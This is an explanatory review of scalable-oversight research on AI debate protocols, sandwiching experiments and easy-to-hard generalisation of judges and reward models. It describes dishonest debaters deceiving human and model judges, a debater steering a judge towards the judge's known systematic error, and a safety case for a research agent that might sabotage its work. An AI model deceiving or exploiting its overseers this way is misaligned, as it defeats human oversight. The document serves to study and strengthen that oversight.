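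The protocol works only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of q subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it and ρ is q.

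For an argument with d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power and keeps Alice's average reward to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

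where η is an error that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Developers could therefore judge from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded.

Only the first of these results requires stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, a capable Bob can still resist it when it is false, but Alice may also lose when it is true. Mathematical proofs usually need every step to be right, so many correct proofs would fail. The researchers suggest checking such proofs with a program and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They also argue that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That is reasonable for medical evidence, but it would rule out some correct conclusions about software, where one wrong line can break a program.

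The proof has other limits. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion when Alice splits a claim into ten parts, so each split can have only a few parts. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the right answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate is needed. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for every answer. An earlier version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects.

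### Choosing what to check by how much depends on it

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol covers the same class of problems but doesn't ask Bob for probabilities. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

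Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some method, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and his chance of finding a false claim is at least 17 in 66, or about 26 per cent. If Alice names only 50 papers, one false claim could overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, so Bob would object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

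The measure of sensitivity is equivalent to the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues prove that a wrong answer loses a debate with d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so a developer who ran 191 debates would have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching the wrong answer. By comparison, if each claim had 99 parts, checking all of the smallest claims would take 970,299 judgements.

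This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for every individual question and Bob can follow the same rules whatever Alice does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument also wins every debate. The debaters no longer need to guess each other's strategy to find their own best one, which should make training easier, though the paper reports no experiments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking about particular claims. Any method that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times, counting Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. In the example, 95 per cent reliability requires at least 58 consultations. This minimum is still multiplied by ρ with every level. At ten levels with ρ equal to 4, a wrong answer might lose only once in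 about a million debates.

For the original 1,000-step argument, where every step must be true, ρ equals 1,000 in a single split. Splitting it in half ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each level, but these multiply to 2^10, or 1,024, so halving doesn't help. The newer protocols keep debaters from benefiting from obfuscation by excluding arguments of this kind or by requiring extra debates for them. To go further, researchers would have to assume more about human judgement than that it can be consulted. Li and colleagues leave open what that further assumption could be.

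### Learning what the judge accepts

These theories assume that the debaters can already predict the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* instead requires the debaters to learn how the judge decides. It also argues that an AI system's advantage over people will probably come less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world. If so, theories about problems that take enormous computation may describe the wrong kind of gap between the debaters and the judge.

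In each round of its model, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer to a question, the two debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the right answers and have to infer them from the verdicts.

Telling each debater only to minimise its losses can fail. If the proposer is right and has an irrefutable argument, the responder loses whatever it says. In the worst case this happens in every round, so every responder strategy has the same worst-case loss, and even always supporting the proposer's answer counts as optimal. In one example, a responder that does this leaves the proposer wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average. If the responder instead counts only the losses it could have avoided, the average total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long training continues.

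Competing debaters can also do worse than cooperating ones. In another example, rival debaters with the improved objective may still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The example is contrived, since the answer to every question but one is "no" and the debaters know this. More importantly, it assumes that the cooperating debaters want the right answer. Debate is meant for models that might prefer a different answer, so this result is a weak reason to have debaters cooperate instead of compete.

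The results on judges' errors are more troubling because they hold even when debaters cooperate in good faith. In one example, the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge never errs. If the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts, placed as badly as possible, the debaters make at least 150 mistakes on average, whatever strategy they use. The best methods for ordinary learning from labelled examples make few more mistakes than there are wrong labels, but in debate the number of mistakes can grow with the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the difficulty of the learning problem. These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close language model training comes to them.

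### What a safety case asks of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that the agent has become good at debate, that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, that it will stay honest while in use, and that its setting can tolerate some mistakes. The judge matters most to the second claim, because a debater can also win by exploiting the judge's errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) say the sketch still has many holes, and want protocols that can cope with systematic errors in human judgement.

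Random errors are easier to handle, but they require more debates. Suppose the judge in Li and colleagues' protocol wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true claims. An honest answer would then win all 191 debates only about 15 per cent of the time, so a developer could no longer reject an answer after one loss, but could count losses instead. If the judge also accepts 1 per cent of false claims, an honest answer would lose about 1 per cent of debates and a wrong one at least 2.5 per cent. Telling those rates apart would take roughly 750 debates.

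Running more debates doesn't help when the judge's errors are systematic. A judge who believed that 91 was prime, but was right about the other 127 numbers, would score 99 per cent on a test of numbers drawn at random from 1 to 128. If Alice had learned of this mistake, she could put the false claim at 91 every time, and Bob would lose even after choosing the correct half seven times in a row. A developer who wants to rely on the judge therefore has to measure its accuracy on the claims that trained debaters steer it towards.

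## How do experiments imitate a judge who is out of its depth?

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers, so they choose such questions and a judge that can't answer them.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design, now known as sandwiching, in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model's ability lies between that of experts, who can do the task reliably, and that of non-experts, who can't. The model knows more than the non-experts but doesn't always give its best answer. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of it without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end.

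*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with medical advice. A language model has learned more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken advice. A group without medical training tries to make it give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. When the group is satisfied, doctors examine the results. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the exercise. They want a method that works at the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the results once a system's knowledge exceeds that of the best experts.

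Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and known answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. One task used exam questions on specialised subjects (the MMLU benchmark). The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and gave participants up to five minutes per question.

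| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. They also learned to ask about each option in a new conversation, so that its earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

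The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants learned the right answer after every question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method had become trustworthy. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task, because these two had scored 84 and 89 per cent alone, well above the model. Including them would have defeated the purpose of the design, but excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails. When the four remaining participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong 19 per cent of the time.

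### Hiding the text, limiting the time or weakening the judge

Researchers have made judges less expert in three main ways, and each gives the judge a different problem.

Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to create a large information gap. If the text is an obscure story, the judge starts out knowing almost nothing about it. In 91 per cent of the debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

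A time limit leaves all the evidence available but prevents the judge from reading it all. Some lies are much easier to catch this way than when the text is hidden. One QuALITY question is about the main concern of an alien ship, and the wrong answer involves bounty hunters, who don't appear in the story. A judge with the text can search it for "bounty" in a few seconds, but a judge who can't see it has to trust the other debater, because no quotation can show that something is missing.

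Using a weaker model as the judge creates a capability gap. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters, and its judges included three weaker models. It covered nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science. The graduate-level science questions were run in two versions, one in which only the debaters saw an article explaining the answer and another in which nobody had an article. Readers can therefore compare an information gap with a capability gap on similar questions.

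*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the capability gap by accuracy, so a judge is weaker than an adviser if it answers fewer questions correctly on its own. This is easy to measure, but a small model's errors may come from trouble with long transcripts or a bias towards whichever answer comes first, rather than from weak reasoning. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judge models have had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. Researchers can at least keep the debater the same and change only the judge, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, so that differences in debating skill don't affect the comparison.

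### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The early debate experiments on QuALITY limited judges' time but let them see the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times higher for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

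The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Accuracy was 63 to 70 per cent with the story alone, 72 to 74 per cent with quotations, and 68 to 72 per cent with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. The quotations helped, but the arguments had no clear benefit. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

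The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a second experiment with counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 trial judges and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent when they also saw arguments and 72.2 per cent when they saw both arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, the share of wrong answers was between 13 and 14 per cent with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

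These results are less damaging to debate than the titles suggest. Every judge in the second experiment had the story and the best quotations for both sides, so it tested whether prose arguments help a reader who already has the evidence. With only 16 judges, it could also have missed a small benefit.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and let the debaters respond to each other. Their 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers scored each judge by

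log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stays at 50 per cent scores −1 before the penalty for extra rounds. One who gives 80 per cent to the right answer scores −0.32, but one who gives 80 per cent to the wrong answer scores −2.32. Judges therefore do best on average by stating their real confidence, and by continuing only if they expect to learn enough to justify the penalty.

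The judges were people in every condition, but the experts could be people or GPT-4:

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate had a significant advantage with human experts (p = 0.04) but not with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and 35 per cent of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

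Michael and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They added consultancy and the GPT-4 experts only partway through data collection, and the group of debaters changed over the same months. Their checks supported the main result, but some of the difference could come from who took part and when.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then found a clear benefit with models as debaters. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second model chose the most persuasive. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer.

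| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 human judges, choosing them for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. They didn't select for accuracy, which would have required the right answers, and they gave the judges no feedback after the initial training. People without help scored 60 per cent on a separate batch of 24 questions, while the main test used 47, so the gain of 28 percentage points is only approximate. The comparison with consultancy is more reliable because it used the same questions.

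Human judges still got 12 per cent of debates wrong. In two thirds of those cases, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In consultancy, judges most often erred because a dishonest consultant had withheld the evidence and their questions failed to bring it out.

The later experiments are consistent with Parrish and colleagues' results. Debate greatly helped judges who would otherwise have had no evidence, but prose arguments did little for judges who could already read the story and the quotations.

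### Finding a sentence is different from following an argument

Khan and colleagues also tested which parts of a debate helped a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both argue and quote, and least accurate when they could only argue, because any prose gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Among the human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations.

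This suggests that debate on QuALITY works largely by finding evidence. A program can confirm that a sentence appears in the story, and a judge who reads ordinary English can usually see what that sentence implies. Khan and colleagues say that the strong and weak sides in their experiment differed only in access to information. They add that a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story if quotations weren't verified.

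Suppose instead that the dispute is about a 40-line proof, which the judge can read in full. The debaters can't settle it by quoting a sentence the judge hasn't seen. The honest debater can point to a mistake in line 17, but the judge still has to work out whether line 17 follows from line 16. If that depends on a theorem the judge doesn't understand, quoting the line again won't help. A quotation tool can confirm that the line appears in the proof, but not that the inference is valid.

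The QuALITY results are still relevant to harder reasoning, because debate is also supposed to help by finding the disputed step. They show that an opponent does more than supply extra text. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did, but judges were less accurate with consultants. Accuracy depended on who had chosen the quotations and whether anyone could object. These experiments don't test the judge's final ruling on a step that is itself hard to assess.

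### What should debate have to beat?

Debate can look better or worse depending on what researchers compare it with. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent when researchers assign the consultant's answer, but in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its answer, the same judge scores whatever the consultant would score alone. On Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text questions, the consultant's preferred answer was right 88 per cent of the time, so this judge would also score 88 per cent. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider assigned consultancy a weak baseline.

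But open consultancy can hide how easily the judge is fooled, so researchers need to report accuracy separately for cases where the consultant is wrong, as Kenton and colleagues did. Judges were less accurate when open consultants chose a wrong answer than when consultants were assigned one. The researchers suggest that models choose wrong answers mostly on hard questions, while assigned wrong answers come from easy and hard questions alike. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions another 2025 critique of assigned consultancy, which proposes measuring how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

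Another baseline is double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. Comparing it with debate helps to show whether debate's benefit comes from hearing both sides or from the contest between them. When each model gets only one turn, the two formats look identical to the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses this to isolate the effect of training, because any remaining difference must come from whether the models learned to beat an opponent or to persuade a judge alone.

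Debate also uses more computation than consultancy. Khan and colleagues equalised how much the judge could read by allowing consultants 300 words per turn and each debater 150. But two debaters who each write 16 candidate arguments in each of three rounds produce 96, compared with 48 for one consultant. A fair comparison would let consultancy use the same amount of computation, for example by answering the question several times and taking a majority vote. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that debate between models was no better for reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of responses. That work used debate to improve the models' own answers, not to help a weaker judge, but it shows why comparisons should equalise computation.

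To express how much a method helps, Khan and colleagues use the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the method − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with full access − accuracy without help).

For the model judges, debate recovers (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62 per cent of the gap, and consultancy recovers about 13 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the score assumed for a judge with the full story. For human judges, debate recovers 97 per cent of the gap if readers with the full story would score 89 per cent, but only 70 per cent if they would score 100.

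### Which score should researchers report?

Most of these experiments measure the judge's accuracy, but developers want to know the accuracy of a model trained on the judge's verdicts, which can be very different. For example, two judges might each choose correctly between two answers 80 per cent of the time. The first has an 80 per cent chance of being right on every question, so right answers earn more reward on average on every question, and a model trained for long enough could learn to answer them all correctly. The second is always right on 80 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest, so a model trained on its verdicts would learn the wrong answer to one question in five. Measuring accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two judges, but asking each of them the same questions several times would.

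Accuracy can also be misleading when most answers are right. Some researchers therefore use macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones, then averages the two. Others use the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones, it equals

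(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The table shows these measures for two invented judges assessing 100 answers. The careful judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers in the set | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 90% | 0.47 | 0 (by convention) |
| Careful | 90 | 89% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
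| Careful | 50 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The judge who accepts everything scores higher on accuracy than the careful one when most of the answers are right. Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation correct this, but they also give the careful judge quite different scores on the two sets, even though its error rates are the same on both. A researcher who compared easy questions, which a model mostly gets right, with hard ones, which it gets right half the time, could mistake this difference for a change in the judge. Reporting separately how often the judge rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones avoids the problem. It also lets readers work out how far to trust the judge's approval for any mix of right and wrong answers.

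### Which questions are hard?

A test of easy-to-hard generalisation also needs a way to rank questions, and every common method has drawbacks.

| Measure of difficulty | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Level of study | School, university or graduate exams | Models may find different things hard from students |
| Number of steps | Disks in the Towers of Hanoi | Extra steps may only repeat easy ones |
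| Readers' mistakes | QuALITY questions that most timed readers got wrong | May reflect slow searching instead of hard reasoning |
| A model's success rate | How many of 128 attempts succeed | Questions that are hard to solve may be easy to check |
| The judge's accuracy without help | Judge's score on the question alone | Selecting questions this way can exaggerate later gains |

These measures may also fail to predict performance when conditions change slightly. Parrish and colleagues expected their timed judges to be especially likely to choose wrong answers that had fooled earlier timed readers. But judges with only the story were right 70 per cent of the time on those questions, compared with 63 per cent on questions whose wrong answers had been chosen by untimed readers. The researchers had no convincing explanation.

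The last drawback in the table can make a judge appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a judge guesses on 100 two-option questions and gets 50 wrong. If researchers label those 50 "hard" and the judge guesses on them again, it will get about 25 right. Its accuracy on the hard set will appear to rise from zero to about 50 per cent, even if it received no useful help in between. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of attempts to rank the questions by difficulty and another to measure the judge's accuracy.

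### Problems with the questions themselves

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that better methods can't raise them much. Suppose a judge scores 90 per cent without help, and mistakes in the answer key limit even a perfect judge to 92.5 per cent. A perfect method could then raise the score by only 2.5 points. With 300 questions in each condition, chance would typically shift the difference between conditions by about the same amount. This problem grows as models improve, since a task that once separated the judge from the debaters may become easy for both.

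Wrong labels are especially common among questions selected for being hard. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions and another 180 are difficult. If researchers keep only these 200 because most readers "fail" them, the share with wrong labels rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Even on Michael and colleagues' questions, which every untimed reader had answered correctly, the debaters thought the marked answer was wrong in about 3 per cent of cases and arguable in another 10 per cent. The researchers therefore put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 per cent. Bad questions contributed to 13 per cent of the wrong verdicts in human debates.

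Models may also have seen the test material in training. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4's training data included them. This does no harm when GPT-4 is a debater, since debaters get the story anyway, but a model judge might remember a story that researchers meant to hide from it. When Khan and colleagues gave model judges only the question and the two answers, the judges scored 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. This is reassuring, though a judge that doesn't recognise a story from the question and answers might still recognise it from a quotation.

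### An experiment that would separate the causes

A judge may do badly on hard questions because it had the wrong training, because it is too weak to follow the arguments, or because a debater deceived it. An experiment could separate these causes by varying one thing at a time. It might use maths problems whose solutions experts have checked, with nothing hidden from the judge. A model that takes no other part in the experiment would sort the problems into easy and hard by how often it solves them.

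The researchers would take judge models of three strengths and train one copy of each on easy problems and another on the same number of hard ones. They would then test every copy on new easy and hard problems. A stronger model would write honest arguments for whatever verdict it believed, and deceptive arguments for accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones. This makes 24 combinations. With 400 right and 400 wrong solutions in each, an error rate of 20 per cent on either kind would have a standard error of two percentage points.

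Here are invented results for the weakest judge with deceptive arguments:

| Training | Easy test: wrong accepted | Easy test: right rejected | Hard test: wrong accepted | Hard test: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 10% | 8% | 45% | 12% |
| Hard problems | 12% | 9% | 18% | 11% |

The judge trained on easy problems accepts wrong solutions 35 percentage points more often on the hard test than on the easy one. This increase could come from poor generalisation or from harder arguments. The judge trained on hard problems accepts only 18 per cent of wrong solutions on the hard test, so suitable training removes 27 of the 35 points. Those 27 points measure the failure of easy-to-hard generalisation. The results on the easy test show that training on hard problems didn't simply produce a better judge overall.

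If the judge trained on hard problems had also accepted 45 per cent, changing the training problems would not have helped. The researchers would then have looked at the stronger judges. If those had rejected the same wrong solutions, the arguments would have been checkable, but not by the weakest judge. If every judge had accepted them, the researchers would have had reason to change the arguments or the protocol.

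Comparing honest and deceptive arguments about the same solutions would show how much damage deception does beyond that of honest mistakes. Testing each judge without arguments would show whether the arguments helped. Every test needs to measure the share of correct solutions the judge rejects, because a judge could appear to resist deception on hard problems by rejecting almost everything.

Experimenters need hard problems with known answers for training in the bottom row of the table and for testing in both hard-test columns. A developer who wants to use a judge on questions nobody can answer has only the results for easy training and an easy test.

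## Do judges trained on easy problems stay accurate on hard ones?

Most studies of generalisation from easy problems to hard ones use models that solve problems. Fewer use models that judge solutions, and hardly any use debates.

### Correct labels on easy problems or faulty labels on hard ones

Developers who lack reliable labels for hard problems have two options. In easy-to-hard generalisation, they train a model only on easy problems, whose answers they know, and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, they ask a weak supervisor to label the hard problems, accept that many labels will be wrong, and hope that a stronger model trained on them won't copy all the mistakes. A chemistry teacher who never went to university has much the same choice when coaching a gifted pupil. The teacher can set school exams with a correct answer key, or university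 exams with a partly guessed one.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure easy-to-hard generalisation by the supervision gap recovered:

(E − U) / (H − U).

All three letters stand for a model's accuracy on hard test questions: E after training on easy questions, H after training on hard ones, and U without any training on the task. For weak-to-strong generalisation, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the performance gap recovered, the same ratio that Khan and colleagues applied to debate, but with different reference scores:

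(S − W) / (C − W).

Here W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels.

Suppose a strong model gets 60 per cent of hard questions right without training, 72 per cent after training on easy questions and 75 per cent after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions recovers 12 of the 15 points gained by training on hard ones, so the supervision gap recovered is 80 per cent. Suppose also that a weak supervisor scores 50 per cent on the hard questions, and the strong model scores 66 per cent after training on its labels. That recovers 16 of the 25 points between the supervisor's 50 per cent and the strong model's 75 per cent, so the performance gap recovered is 64 per cent. But the strong model would have scored 60 per cent without the labels, so they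 added only 6 of those 16 points. Hase and colleagues use the untrained strong model as their baseline because in their experiments it greatly outperformed weaker models that had trained on the task.

Both ratios become unreliable when the gap is small. If training on hard questions adds only two points, a one-point error in E causes a 50-percentage-point error in the supervision gap recovered.

### Solvers trained on easy questions

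Hase and colleagues trained language models to answer questions, not to judge answers. The questions covered school science, high-school and college maths and science, general knowledge and grade-school maths. They separated easy from hard in seven ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They gave their main model, Llama-2-70B, eight or ten worked examples in its prompt, or trained it on 160.

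Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap. On the college questions, the share stayed near 100 per cent for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When the researchers assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, training on easy questions more often than not gave better results on the hard test for the same budget. They suggest that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is.

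The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college test questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74 per cent of the gap, and third-grade science examples recovered 57 per cent. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before, so some of the apparent generalisation may have been memory.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the past results of thousands of language models. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

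1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

and found the abilities and difficulties that best explained which models had got which questions right. They then sorted each of six datasets into ten bands of difficulty, trained on one band and tested on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bands. Its benefit shrank as the distance grew, and some models ended up below their untrained score.

Kordi and colleagues found that people's ideas of difficulty poorly predicted which questions were difficult for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with their measure of difficulty for models on grade-school maths, but −0.08 on competition maths. Questions that people call easy may therefore include many that are hard for models, which would make easy-to-hard generalisation look better than it is. This can't fully explain the disagreement, since Hase and colleagues also found good generalisation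 with a measure based on models' performance. Another possible reason is that Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which may have had less to gain from further training.

### Ranking solutions to harder problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested judges on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They used the easy problems to train one model to write solutions and another, the reward model, to score them. They then used the reward model's scores to choose among solutions to problems at every level. Both models were versions of Llemma, a maths model with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

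They compared three types of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from whether each solution's final answer is right. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. People labelled the steps in one dataset (PRM800K), and an automatic method estimated the labels in another (Math-Shepherd). A combined model learns from both outcome and step labels.

To choose an answer, Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to a problem. In best-of-n, they took the solution with the highest score. In weighted voting, they added up the scores of all the solutions that reached the same answer. In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The right answer is 10 metres, but a simple majority vote would have chosen 36, by 139 votes to 99. A typical solution for 36 mixed up hours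 and seconds. The combined reward model gave the solutions for 10 a total score of 23.7 and those for 36 a total of 11.3, so weighted voting chose 10.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could improve the choice among a 34-billion-parameter model's solutions. The outcome and process models were about equally good at choosing among solutions, with the process model slightly ahead on hard problems. The combined model did best with human step labels, but adding outcome training made no significant difference with automatic labels, perhaps because those labels already came from final answers.

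Sun and colleagues also measured how well the 7-billion-parameter reward models judged steps and whole solutions, using equal numbers of right and wrong examples:

| Reward model | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

(This table uses the same label for the outcome and process models, but the accompanying text makes clear which is which.) The process model was the best at judging steps but the worst at judging whole solutions. Ought's experiment with film reviews had a similar problem, because judges could accept every subclaim and still be wrong about the conclusion.

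These accuracy figures don't separate easy problems from hard ones. Sun and colleagues measured generalisation mainly by how many problems the system solved after ranking candidate solutions, which is less demanding than deciding whether to accept an answer. Suppose a judge gives right solutions a score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3 on easy problems, but 0.45 and 0.15 on hard problems. It ranks the solutions perfectly at both levels, but a developer who accepts only those scoring above 0.5 will reject every correct solution to a hard problem. The ranking comparisons also used only reward models trained on easy problems, so they don't show how much better a judge trained on hard problems would have done.

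The researchers repeated the test with programming problems, training an outcome reward model only on the introductory level. These are the results with 34-billion-parameter models:

| Level | Problems | One program, no choice | Judge's choice from 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100 | 21.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview | 300 | 3.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 100 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

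The judge helped at every level. When at least one of the 16 programs was correct, the judge found a correct one for about 68 per cent of introductory problems, 58 per cent of interview problems and 38 per cent of competition problems. This fall may not mean that the judge got worse, because harder problems probably had fewer correct programs among the 16, and the judge's competition score represents only three problems. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the share was close to 50 per cent at all three levels.

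### Training on the judge's scores

Sun and colleagues also used process reward models to train the 7-billion-parameter solver by reinforcement learning, including on hard problems whose answers they withheld. They ran the experiment with example solutions from two datasets, PRM800K and MetaMath. The table shows the solver's accuracy with one algorithm, PPO:

| Further training | PRM800K, easy test | PRM800K, hard test | MetaMath, easy test | MetaMath, hard test |
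|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Easy problems, known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| All problems, reward model and known easy answers | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| All problems, known answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |

Training with the reward model gave better results than training on known answers to every problem, including the hard ones. This is the most hopeful finding for a developer who has no answers to hard problems, but most of the improvement was on easy ones. The accuracy figures imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 12.2 to 14.9 per cent on hard problems represents seven more solved, and the rise from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent represents three. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

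Another algorithm, iterative DPO, gave a worse result. On the MetaMath data, a solver trained this way on easy problems scored 16.0 per cent on the hard test. When the researchers added hard problems, rewarded only by the easy-trained reward model, its score fell to 10.7 per cent. The training method, as well as the judge, may therefore affect whether the judge's scores are good enough to train on.

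### Why judging may transfer better than solving

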